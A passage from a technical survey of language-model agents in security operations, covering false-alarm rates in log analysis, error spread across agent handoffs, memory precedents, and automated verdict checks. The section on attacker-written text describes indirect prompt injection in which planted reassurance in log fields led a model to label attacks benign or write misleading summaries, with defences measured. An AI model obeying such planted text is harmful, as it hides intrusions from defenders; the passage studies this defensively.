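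On the other three tasks, the false-alarm rates look low because the researchers divided by the number of log lines. On the OpTC persistence task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. It found all four real cases but also reported 34 false ones, so only about one in nine of its claims was right. GPT-5 found three of the four and made three false claims.

The models were not overly suspicious about everything. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both OpTC data thefts without any false alarms, though two thefts are too few to show much. All of the models struggled to find lateral movement on OpTC. The best found 7 of 19 instances, and GPT-5 found only one.

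#### Prompts, log formats and model size

The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt and compared them on four of the models, leaving out GPT-5 because of its cost. For most tasks, the second version described the attack behaviour more precisely and ruled out common sources of false alarms, such as temporary files. It also asked for more reasoning before the verdict. On exfiltration, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.62 and Llama's from 0.04 to 0.40, mostly because both models made fewer false claims. Part of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers had revised the prompts after studying false alarms from some of the lab scenarios.

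On classification, the second prompt raised Llama's F1 from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. A SOC that changes models should therefore retest its prompts.

The log format also affected the results, and the best format differed between models. In the compact format, each line describes one action between two objects, such as a process writing a file. The format reduced one Windows log from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. On the same five harmless lab cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 of 21 chunks in the compact format but only 7 of 32 chunks of raw logs. Of the three lab attacks available in both formats, GPT-5 mini caught none in the compact format and all three in the raw logs, while Llama caught all three in the compact format and two in the raw logs.

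Larger models did not reliably do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was as prone to false suspicion as the smaller Flash, and Llama 4 Maverick had the best lab result for classification. A higher price therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, though there were too few scenarios to show that small models are generally as good.

### What happens when a system splits the logs

Many investigations involve more log data than a model can read at once. A simple design has the model judge each chunk and treats the whole case as an attack if it flags any of them. If f is the false-alarm rate per chunk and n is the number of chunks, and if errors in different chunks are independent, then

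chance of flagging a harmless case = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

GPT-5's lab rate of 14.3% per chunk becomes 1 − 0.857⁴, or about 46%, for a case with four chunks. The rate climbs quickly with longer logs:

| False-alarm rate per chunk | 1 chunk | 4 chunks | 15 chunks | 28 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (GPT-5, lab) | 14% | 46% | 90% | 99% |
| 8.3% (GPT-5, OpTC) | 8% | 29% | 73% | 91% |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 1% | 4% | 14% | 25% |

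The harmless lab cases averaged about four chunks, and the harmless OpTC cases about 15. The longest OpTC case filled 28 chunks, although it covered only one minute of activity on one machine. A model with a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk would be excellent by AuditBench's standards, but it would still flag about a quarter of harmless cases of that length.

The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Chunks from the same case often contain the same odd file name, so false alarms will tend to cluster in a few cases. GPT-5's three flagged lab chunks could come from one, two or three of the five harmless cases, so it flagged between 20% and 60% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro left only three chunks unflagged, enough to clear the shortest case at most, so at least four of the five would have gone to an analyst.

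Larger chunks didn't help Gemini. The Pro model flagged 74% of harmless lab chunks at 200 lines, 86% at 400 lines and 100% at both 800 and 1,600 lines, presumably because a longer chunk is more likely to contain something odd. At 1,600 lines, that meant all seven chunks, and therefore all five cases. The number of false alarms still fell from 29 to 7 because there were fewer chunks to flag. Comparisons of chunk sizes should therefore count wrongly flagged cases, since counting flagged chunks may make the worst setting look like the best.

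Requiring two flagged chunks would reduce the 46% to about 10% under the same assumptions, but it would miss an attack that leaves traces in only one chunk. A better approach is probably to treat each flagged chunk as a lead. The system can then combine the suspicious lines from all the chunks, add the surrounding records, and give one verdict on the whole case.

### Good explanations for wrong verdicts

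A model that flags a harmless case also explains why, and the explanation can be convincing. AuditBench scored explanations from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the researchers' description of the attack. The averages were 3.79 for classification, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, gave these scores. Two researchers also rated a sample of 30 explanations, and Gemini's score was within one point of their consensus for 93% of them. But Gemini scored explanations only when the tested model had correctly found an attack, so an analyst can't use the scores to judge whether a verdict with a good explanation is more likely to be right.

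Anand and colleagues checked the models' explanations for 19 false alarms against the logs. At least four of the five models had raised each alarm. Of the 19 false alarms, 18 relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks, and 17 on the order of events. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation described a task named "clear_logs" as the "most damning evidence". GPT-5 flagged the same activity because the task ran a batch file "whose name implies deletion of security log archives".

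A reviewer will find both the task and the batch file in the logs, but their purpose was inferred from the name without other evidence. To test that inference, the reviewer would have to open the batch file, find out who installed it, or see whether it runs every night on other machines.

Agreement between models is also limited evidence. Most false alarms came from only one or two models (350 of them in the compact format), so a vote among different models would remove many, but not the 19 that nearly all the models shared. Models that have learned similar patterns of what an attack looks like will flag the same file names as suspicious.

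In four of the 19 cases, the models' suspicion was reasonable. The activity included switching off system integrity checks and changing Outlook's spam settings. DARPA had labelled it benign, but some security teams would want to know about it.

### Why some systems see too many attacks and others too few

The over-suspicion in AuditBench seems to conflict with the results of ALERT-BENCH, where five common agent designs dismissed 40% to 70% of attacks. The tests used different models, but their different task setups probably explain much of the difference.

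In AuditBench, the model receives hundreds of log lines and has to look for an attack. Almost any busy computer produces something odd in that many lines, and each new chunk is another chance for a false alarm. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to find the evidence itself, and if its searches return nothing, it has little to mistake for an attack.

ALERT-BENCH shows how far instructions can shift errors from missed attacks to false alarms. With GPT-4.1 and the Direct-Prompt design, the published scores work out to 91 missed attacks and one false alarm. AIDA used the same model, alerts and search tools but had stricter instructions about dismissing alerts. Before any review, its investigating agent's proposed verdicts contained 7 missed attacks and 43 false alarms. The seven mail logins were one of those false alarms. The agent argued, in part, that it had found nothing to establish a harmless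 explanation.

Supplying the evidence doesn't always make a model overly suspicious. Jajodia and colleagues gave four models an intrusion alert and a recording of the network traffic, and asked whether the alert was a true or a false positive:

| Model | False alerts recognised | Real attacks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 of 80 | 52 of 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73 of 80 | 54 of 55 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 68 of 80 | 51 of 55 |
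| GPT-4o-mini | 46 of 80 | 47 of 55 |

GPT-5 did much better here than on AuditBench. The alert specified what to check, and the question didn't favor either answer. The task may also have been easier, since the traffic came from public datasets that the models could have seen in training. In their longer investigations, Jajodia and colleagues also rewrote questions that presupposed an attack. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan instead of which address had carried it out.

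A SOC therefore can't assume that a model known to be cautious or suspicious in one system will behave the same way in another. If an agent misses attacks because its searches come back empty, telling it to be more suspicious may produce more false alarms without finding the missing records.

### Text written by the attacker

Logs of an attack contain text that the attacker chose, such as the web address they requested, the user name they tried or the name of a file they uploaded. The sender chooses almost all the text in an email. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider that keeps accurate logs passes the attacker's text on to every program that reads them. If one of those programs is a language model, the attacker's words arrive in the same prompt as the SOC's instructions. The model may follow them as instructions or accept them as evidence that the activity is approved.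 This is called indirect prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They generated artificial log entries and planted text in one field of each malicious entry. The model then had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text and four levels of protection, with 120 malicious entries in each combination. An attacker will presumably use whatever works best, so the table gives the success rate of the most effective kind:

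| Protection | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Advice not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Direct instructions to the model never changed a label. The 68% came from false reassurance that claimed to have authority behind it. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards calling alerts real in the test by Jajodia and colleagues, so a model that too often flags ordinary logs can evidently still be misled by an attacker's text vouching for the activity.

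Summaries were the weakest point. In the condition with a 96% success rate, most summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, and none labelled it benign outright. An automatic check that searches for the word "benign" would therefore find nothing wrong, and an analyst who reads only the summary may not know to check the log.

To separate data from instructions, the software can mark the fields by putting each value inside labelled boundaries and telling the model that the contents are untrusted. This cut the success rate of false reassurance on labels from 68% to 15%, but it did much less for summaries. A keyword filter helped with summaries, though it can remove only wording that its developers anticipated.

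Restricting the model to a fixed set of outputs stops planted text from appearing in the answer, but the model still reads that text. False reassurance on labels worked 33% of the time with this restriction, compared with 15% with marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with the fixed outputs. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly worked even without protection. For the two kinds that did work, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

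These percentages come from one older model reading artificial logs, and newer models may resist such text better. But the attackers in the test could not see the model's answers and adjust their text, and the model had no tools that they could misuse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted telemetry led agents to compromise the computer systems they managed. A filter based on the structure of the telemetry blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. Such a filter may have an advantage over a list of suspicious words if its designers can reliably tell which fields outsiders can write to.

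An attacker can also mislead a model without addressing it. If models judge programs by their names, a malicious program with an ordinary name may pass as routine. AuditBench did not include attempts to evade the model, so its results don't show how often this would work.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields behind any judgement that activity is harmless. The software can then check who controls those fields. For example, whoever is trying to log in supplies the user name, while the server records the result. An intruder who controls the server may be able to falsify that result too.

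Comparing several sources helps only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong in the same way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether logs, performance measurements and records of individual requests are consistent, but warns that related sources can agree and still be wrong. If a web server and a network sensor both record the same reassuring text from a request, their agreement proves only that someone sent the text.

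## Passing findings from step to step: how errors grow, fade or become hard to see

An investigation passes findings from one step to the next, and each step may see only part of what the previous one saw. Each transfer is called a handoff. In *CORTEX* (2025), a design for alert triage, one agent chooses a workflow for the alert, other agents collect evidence, and a final agent writes the report. A single agent also makes a handoff when it condenses a long series of searches into a few lines and continues from those.

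A mistake in an early step can disappear in later steps, remain unchanged, or become part of a conclusion, where it's much harder to recognise.

### The simple formula and its limits

Suppose an investigation has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent. Then

chance that every step is right = pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and eight steps, this gives 66%. To get all eight steps right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. The formula shows why a long investigation shouldn't be judged by how well each step performs alone, but it's a poor estimate of how often the verdict is wrong.

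One reason is that a later step can correct an earlier mistake. Let q be the chance that a step spoils a correct finding and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If e is the share of findings that are wrong before a step, then

share wrong after the step = e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × q

With q = 0.05 and no repair, 34% of findings are wrong after eight steps, as in the simple formula. If each step also repairs 30% of the wrong findings it receives (r = 0.3), only 14% are wrong after eight steps. The share then levels off at q ÷ (q + r), so further steps hardly change it.

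The same equation shows when an extra step does harm. Tsegai and colleagues tested two agent designs that review their own verdicts in the same context, where the model can still see all its earlier reasoning. For one of them, Chain-of-Verification, the published scores imply that 120 of the 1,247 verdicts were wrong before the review. The review corrected 25 of these (21%) but spoiled 132 of the 1,127 correct ones (12%), so the number of wrong verdicts rose to 227. The review was less than twice as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a correct one. To avoid adding errors overall, it would have had to be more than nine times as likely, because correct verdicts were so much more common.

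Self-Refine, the other design, corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of those 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a model or a context. Steps that share a weakness tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all eight are right could then be anywhere from 66% to 95%, so the formula may underestimate it. But assuming independence also makes repeated checks look more reliable than they are. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 0.8%, but if all three miss the same errors, they still miss 20%.

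ALERT-BENCH gives a rough idea of how often agents that share a model miss the same attacks. If its five agent designs had missed attacks independently, all five would have missed about 9 of the same attacks, but they missed 26. Some of the overlap must come from alerts that are hard for any system, since 20 of the 26 came from one kind of website scan.

### How planted errors became harder to detect

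In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios, a writer agent turned these into a report, and a reviewer agent checked that the report was consistent. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini.

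The experiment used 140 questions. After the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its text, planting 346 errors in total. It raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In one of the paper's examples, the researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and adds that supply-chain trouble caused them. The reviewer, who has no access to the filings, finds the report consistent and approves it.

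Singh and Pawar then looked for the planted errors in the text from each stage. They used a judge model (GPT-4o) that had no access to the correct figures, and a program that compared numbers with reference figures.

| Text examined | Judge model | Comparison with reference figures | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
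| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods lost the most at the first handoff, where plain figures became calculated ones, such as growth rates. A reader can't check a growth rate without knowing which two numbers went into it. The reviewer agent changed little because it mostly edited the text and had nothing to compare it with.

Stronger judges caught more errors but still missed some. On the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to find, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Every model was better at catching errors in percentages than in dollar amounts, presumably because a profit margin that is 12 points off looks strange, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for the judges, so the better scores could partly come from flagging more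 figures overall, including correct ones.

Some of the decline also has a harmless explanation, since a later agent may omit a wrong figure, so there is nothing left to find. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 96.8% of the planted errors were present in the researcher's text but only 60.7% in the final report. Some of the 23.7% of errors that neither method found after review were therefore probably no longer in the report, although conclusions based on them may have remained.

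### Checks at each handoff and at the end

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a single check after the final agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates were ordinary programs that compared numbers with reference figures. If a number was wrong, the gate marked it and instructed the next agent to use the corrected value.

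| | No check | One check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The lower quality score is less worrying because the scoring covered only whether a report was consistent, and a report built on a false figure can be consistent. The score did reflect a real problem, though. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one.

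Timing isn't the only cause of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2%. The final check could detect errors, but no agent came after it to correct them. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back. In a SOC, a late check can be useful even if it corrects nothing, because it can stop the dismissal and pass the case to a person.

#### Why the escape rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also use the gates to model how errors spread. The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so they give the chances of escape as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If these were independent, then

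chance of escaping all three gates = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured share of errors in the final reports was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which a program may fail to match.

A bigger problem is that the gates mostly caught the same errors. The percentages correspond to 261, 179 and 37 catches, but these covered only 266 different errors. The other 80, or 23.1%, got past all three gates, more than twice the share expected from the multiplication. The final figure is lower than 23.1% because later agents dropped some of these errors.

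The 89.3% escape rate also makes late detection look less effective than it was, because it is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that had already disappeared. With gates in place, only about 85 were still in the writer's text, and the third gate caught 37, or up to 44% of the errors it could have found. Late detection was still harder in this experiment.

The first gate provided nearly all of the benefit, and the other two caught only five errors that it had missed. This is partly because the researchers planted every error before the first gate. An agent that misreads correct records makes its mistake later, where the first gate can't catch it.

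### Errors that vanish and errors that stay

Whether an error survives depends heavily on what kind of error it is. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations, where each stage used the result of the one before. A single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent carried out all the stages. The researchers then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan approval, with stages for intake, risk, compliance and approval. Each fault had 30 runs in each version. The table shows how often the final answer was still correct:

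| Planted fault | Calculation chain | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is unclear | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong material | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed visibly, the agent could do the calculation itself. With the last three faults, the agent had a plausible value to continue with, and it never recovered. Retrying a step while the fault remained produced the same error. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did no better overall. It recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs, but it recovered from unclear instructions less often than Sonnet did.

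In chains of three to seven stages, the three unrecoverable faults corrupted every later stage. This was nearly inevitable because each stage had to use the previous stage's result in its own calculation. An investigation is less rigid, since an agent can sometimes reach the right verdict despite a wrong detail.

The most useful result for a SOC is that telling an agent to be critical did little unless the agent also had something reliable to compare with. When the researchers gave it a trusted earlier value and told it to correct anything odd, it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. With the same instruction but no trusted value, it recovered from 8%, no more than without the instruction.

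Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report a more encouraging result. They had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The errors arose naturally, and each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, an automatic score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

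| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents also removed or distorted correct statements. In a security investigation, a deleted statement could be the only mention of a login that doesn't fit the harmless explanation.

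It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having more steps. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, since each model's average score matches the average for its position. The improvement may therefore have come from Llama making fewer unsupported claims than the other models. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when the researchers put it last. This suggests that the earlier agents' work did help, but by less than the main runs imply.

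These studies seem to disagree because their agents had different information. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could compare an answer with the original question and with what they had learned about photosynthesis in training. Singh and Pawar's reviewer could do neither, because it had no filings and could hardly know a company's exact costs. A SOC agent is usually in the same position as that reviewer. For example, no model learned in training which laptop had a certain network address this morning, so a later step can correct an error about this only by looking up the address again.

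### One wrong host, followed through a case

In this invented example, a network sensor reports at 09:40 that the address 10.20.4.17 contacted a server linked to malware. The sensor records only the address, so the agent has to find out which computer was using it.

At 13:02, the agent looks the address up in the inventory, which lists the current holder as BUILD-07, a server that builds software. But the network reassigns addresses during the day. At 09:40 the address belonged to a laptop in the finance department, and BUILD-07 received it at 11:15.

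| Step | What the step passes on | What could still reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the host | "10.20.4.17 is BUILD-07" | The log of address assignments at 09:40 |
| Build a timeline | "09:30 build starts, 09:38 server downloads software packages" | The connection from the alert is missing from BUILD-07's records |
| Explain the activity | "The alert reflects a package download during a build" | Comparing the download's destination with the one in the alert |
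| Write the summary | "Routine build activity on BUILD-07. No sign of compromise." | Nothing in the text itself |

Apart from the host lookup, every search worked and every record was genuine. BUILD-07 did start a build at 09:30 and download packages. A reviewer who opens the records behind the timeline will find them all, and may become more confident in the verdict even though nobody has searched the finance laptop.

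The last column contains less evidence after each handoff. At the beginning, one lookup would identify the correct host. By the end, the summary no longer contains the address or the destination, so a reader has no reason to suspect that the host is wrong. The wording also becomes more certain. The inventory showed which host held the address at 13:02, but the summary names that host for 09:40 without qualification.

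Agents can also interpret the same word differently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a power-grid agent describes a substation as "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean that the substation has been repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads it. The word "clean" carries a similar risk in a SOC. One agent may use it for a file that antivirus engines didn't flag, and the next may apply it to the whole computer.

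#### How much of this comes from security tests

The case combines several links, and researchers have measured them in different fields:

| Link | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Empty searches go together with wrong dismissals | Alert triage (Tsegai and colleagues) |
| Reviewing a verdict in the same context spoils correct verdicts | Alert triage (Tsegai and colleagues) |
| A summary leaves out or plays down an attack | Artificial security logs with text planted by an attacker (Pandey and Bhujang) |
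| An error becomes harder to detect after a handoff | Financial reports (Singh and Pawar) |
| An error corrupts all later stages | Calculations (Chen and colleagues) |
| Later agents correct, weaken or delete false claims | General knowledge (Jamshidi and colleagues) |

We therefore mostly infer from work on finance and arithmetic how a wrong host could lead to a confident summary. The mechanism very likely carries over to security, because a SOC summary also turns checkable facts into prose. The percentages probably don't, because financial reports consist largely of numbers that a program can match, while much of an investigation involves interpreting what an action meant.

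### What a handoff should carry

Most of the damage in the invented case comes from lost provenance, the information about where a claim came from. If the first step had passed on more than its conclusion, the mistake would have been easy to find:

| Item | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Claim | 10.20.4.17 was BUILD-07 |
| Record identifier | Inventory entry 5512 |
| Query | Current holder of 10.20.4.17 |
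| Time window | 13:02 only |
| Open gaps | Holder at 09:40 not checked |

Even if the agent misses the gap, a simple program can check whether the time window includes the time of the alert. Rejecting any host identification that fails this check would have stopped the error in this case at the first handoff, without a language model or anyone knowing the correct host.

The query matters because a record identifier shows only what the agent found. To judge what the agent could have missed, whoever handles a later step needs to know what it searched for, in which source, and how the search ended. Open gaps need their own field because summaries tend to leave out statements such as "The login records for Tuesday were unavailable", which read awkwardly in an otherwise smooth report.

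AIDA, the system by Tsegai and colleagues, works in roughly this way. Its agents share a ledger where they can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. The ledger holds the alert, search results, proposed verdicts and objections to them. Each proposed verdict must cite the entries that support it. If an agent changes its verdict in a later round, the earlier verdict and its evidence remain available. AIDA has a much lower miss rate than the other designs, but it differs from them in several ways, so it's unclear how much the ledger contributes.

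Including identifiers in a handoff doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. A claim can cite a real record that doesn't support it, as when the explanation in the invented case cites a genuine package download. With the identifiers, someone can check such a claim with reasonable effort. Singh and Pawar didn't test handoffs of this kind, but they note that structured fields or citations might reduce the problem without gates.

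#### Where to put the gates

The gates in the financial experiment compared each figure with the correct answer, with quotations from the filings, and with the researcher agent's text from before the errors were added. A SOC has no correct answer to compare against, because finding it is the purpose of the investigation. A gate can still check whether a summary reports the retrieved records correctly, but an accurate summary will pass even if the agent retrieved the wrong host's records.

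How much a gate can do therefore depends on the claim:

- Counts, times, addresses and user names should match the cited record exactly, and a program can compare them.
- The link between an address and a host, or between an account and a person, needs a second source that covers the right time.
- A claim about purpose, such as "this was maintenance", usually has no single record to match. The gate can require supporting evidence, such as a change ticket, but a program can't easily judge whether that evidence is good enough.

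The best place for a gate is just before a step that makes a claim harder to check. A gate should check a host's identity before the agent builds a timeline, and counts and times before a model turns them into prose. When a report merges findings from several agents, a gate should check each finding before the merge, because afterwards it may be impossible to tell which agent contributed what.

A final check before dismissal is still worth having, despite the weak result for the one at the end of the financial chain. No earlier check can catch mistakes made in the last steps. The final check can also look for missing required evidence, which is a different test, and a second agent can review the conclusion at this point.

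Gates can wrongly stop sound cases, and these mistakes compound across steps just as other errors do. If four gates each independently send 2% of sound cases to an analyst, together they stop 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. For a SOC with 9,950 harmless alerts a day, that means roughly 770 extra escalations. Singh and Pawar's gates were wrong in only one of 266 interventions, but they had reference answers. A gate should therefore request one specific lookup first and involve a person only if the lookup doesn't settle the matter.

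### When a closed case affects later ones

An error can also spread from one investigation to others if the SOC reuses its closed cases, which it may do in three ways.

An agent with a memory can retrieve similar past cases and use their verdicts as precedents. In the invented example, the memory might now contain the note "connections to this server are package downloads, benign". When the finance laptop contacts the same server the next day, the agent may find the note and close the alert. Even if it identifies the laptop correctly this time, it could still get the case wrong, because the note applies to any machine that contacts the server.

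A suppression rule stops certain alerts from reaching triage. No agent investigates them, so if the rule is wrong, there's no trace in which someone could later discover the error. The organisations that whitelisted 3CX's application in 2023 did something similar by hand.

Finally, a SOC may use the verdicts from closed cases as labels to train a classifier or adjust a model. A wrong dismissal then becomes an example of harmless activity. If the SOC also tests the new model against old verdicts, the test counts repeating the mistake as a right answer and a correct escalation as a false alarm.

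A simple calculation shows how quickly precedents can become a problem. Suppose each wrong closure leads, on average, to m further wrong closures. If m is less than 1, then

total wrong closures from one mistake = 1 + m + m² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

With m = 0.5, one mistake leads to two wrong closures, including the original. With m = 0.9, it leads to ten. If m is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until someone removes the precedent or the matching alerts stop. A SOC is unlikely to know its own m, but can lower it by limiting how many cases a precedent applies to and how long the precedent stays valid.

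Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, tested a memory of this kind on a related security task. Their system judges warnings from tools that scan program code for vulnerabilities, most of which are false alarms. It stores patterns from past false alarms and retrieves them when a similar warning appears. The researchers compared a fixed memory with two that kept learning from feedback, one of which checked each update before saving it:

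| Memory | False alarms recognised | Real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% | 3 of 6 |
| Updated without checks | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Updated with checks | 87.4% | 3 of 6 |

With unchecked updates, the system dismissed every warning in the test, including the real vulnerabilities. Its F1 score for recognising false alarms was still the highest of the three, at 0.977, because nearly all the warnings were false. A team using only that score would have chosen the worst memory. Checking the updates prevented the additional harm, but the system still dismissed half of the real vulnerabilities.

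This evidence is weak because it includes only six real vulnerabilities, and parts of the paper's discussion still treat the comparison as hypothetical ("if the actual results show the same pattern"). Code warnings also differ from SOC alerts, since the code stays the same while someone examines it. The argument about suppression rules and training labels is based on how they work, not on a measured rate.

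Singh and Pawar recommend checking a claim before writing it to memory, since every later agent that reads it may repeat it. For a SOC, this could mean that a dismissal doesn't become a precedent, rule or label until it has been reviewed. A stored precedent should also include its conditions, such as the host, account and program involved, so that an agent doesn't apply a verdict about a build server to a laptop.

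Each precedent, rule and label should also keep the number of the case it came from. If the SOC later learns that the finance laptop was compromised, it can find and remove those based on the wrong closure, then reopen the cases that relied on them. Without the case number, the team could correct the original verdict while a rule derived from it continues to suppress alerts.

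## Checking a conclusion automatically before the case is closed

Once an agent has reached a verdict, the system can check it before closing the case. A gate between two steps tests one finding, while this check looks at the finished argument. Designers usually choose from four methods, and each gives the system different information:

| Check | What it works from | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
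| The same agent rereads its work | Its own reasoning and the records it retrieved | Nothing new, unless it searches again |
| Several runs vote | The verdicts of separate investigations | Runs may find different records, but the vote counts only verdicts |
| A separate agent challenges the verdict | The verdict and the records, without the earlier reasoning | A fresh reading, and new records if it can ask for more searches |
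| A program compares claims with records | The summary and the stored records | Whether the text reports the records correctly |

### Rereading without new evidence

Self-review is the easiest check to build, because it needs only another prompt. In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 had more wrong verdicts after reviewing its own work than before, both when it criticised its verdict (Self-Refine) and when it answered its own checking questions (Chain-of-Verification). The counts of missed attacks and false alarms below follow from the scores that Tsegai and colleagues published:

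| Design | Wrong verdicts repaired | Correct verdicts broken | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 109 before, 115 after | 8 before, 65 after |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 104 before, 158 after | 16 before, 69 after |

Self-Refine changed 73 dismissals into escalations, but most of those alerts were harmless. Overall, it caught six fewer attacks than before the review.

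A review like this can lower accuracy because the model has no more evidence than it had the first time. Instructing the model to look for faults probably pushes it to change something, usually a correct verdict. A simple safeguard would let a review change a verdict only after retrieving a new record. This would have blocked 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, and at least 58 of those 74 were harmful.

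The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates revision based on the model's own knowledge from revision guided by outside feedback, such as search results. Gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested self-review on maths problems and found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. The DeepSeek figure represents only about five of 30 errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, these results give no reason to expect a stronger model to correct a larger share of its errors.

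By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that both kinds of revision raised benchmark scores, and that the gains were steadier when models consulted outside sources. The disagreement may partly come from the type of task, since a model can redo a calculation from the text of a maths problem but can't find out who used a password by rereading the login records.

### Voting on separate investigations

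In ALERT-BENCH, Self-Consistency takes the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations. It still dismissed 122 of the 225 attacks (54.2%). The published totals imply that a single ReAct run missed 116.

Simple arithmetic shows why a vote may not help. If each run misses a given attack with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that a majority of three misses it = 3p² − 2p³

With a majority vote across three runs, a miss rate of 20% falls to about 10%, a rate of 50% stays the same, and a rate of 80% rises to about 90%. Voting therefore reduces misses for attacks that the agent usually recognises but increases them for those it usually misses. It can also discard evidence, since one run that finds the attacker's requests can be outvoted by two that found nothing. Pooling the records from all three runs and judging them together would probably be better.

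A SOC could instead escalate an alert if any run classifies it as an attack. Applied to all five designs in ALERT-BENCH, this rule would have missed only 26 attacks, but it would have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%). With 9,950 harmless alerts a day, that rate would produce about 1,400 unnecessary escalations a day.

### A separate agent challenges the verdict

AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built in response to these failures, gives the investigation and its review to different agents. They communicate through their shared ledger, and each alert goes through these steps:

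1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what to search for, with up to five searches per round. It then commits to a proposed verdict, cites the ledger entries behind it and states its confidence.
2. The Executor runs each search. It is an ordinary program without a language model, and it records whether the search found records, matched nothing or failed.
3. The Adversary sees the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It first checks that the facts cited are in the ledger. It can then object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
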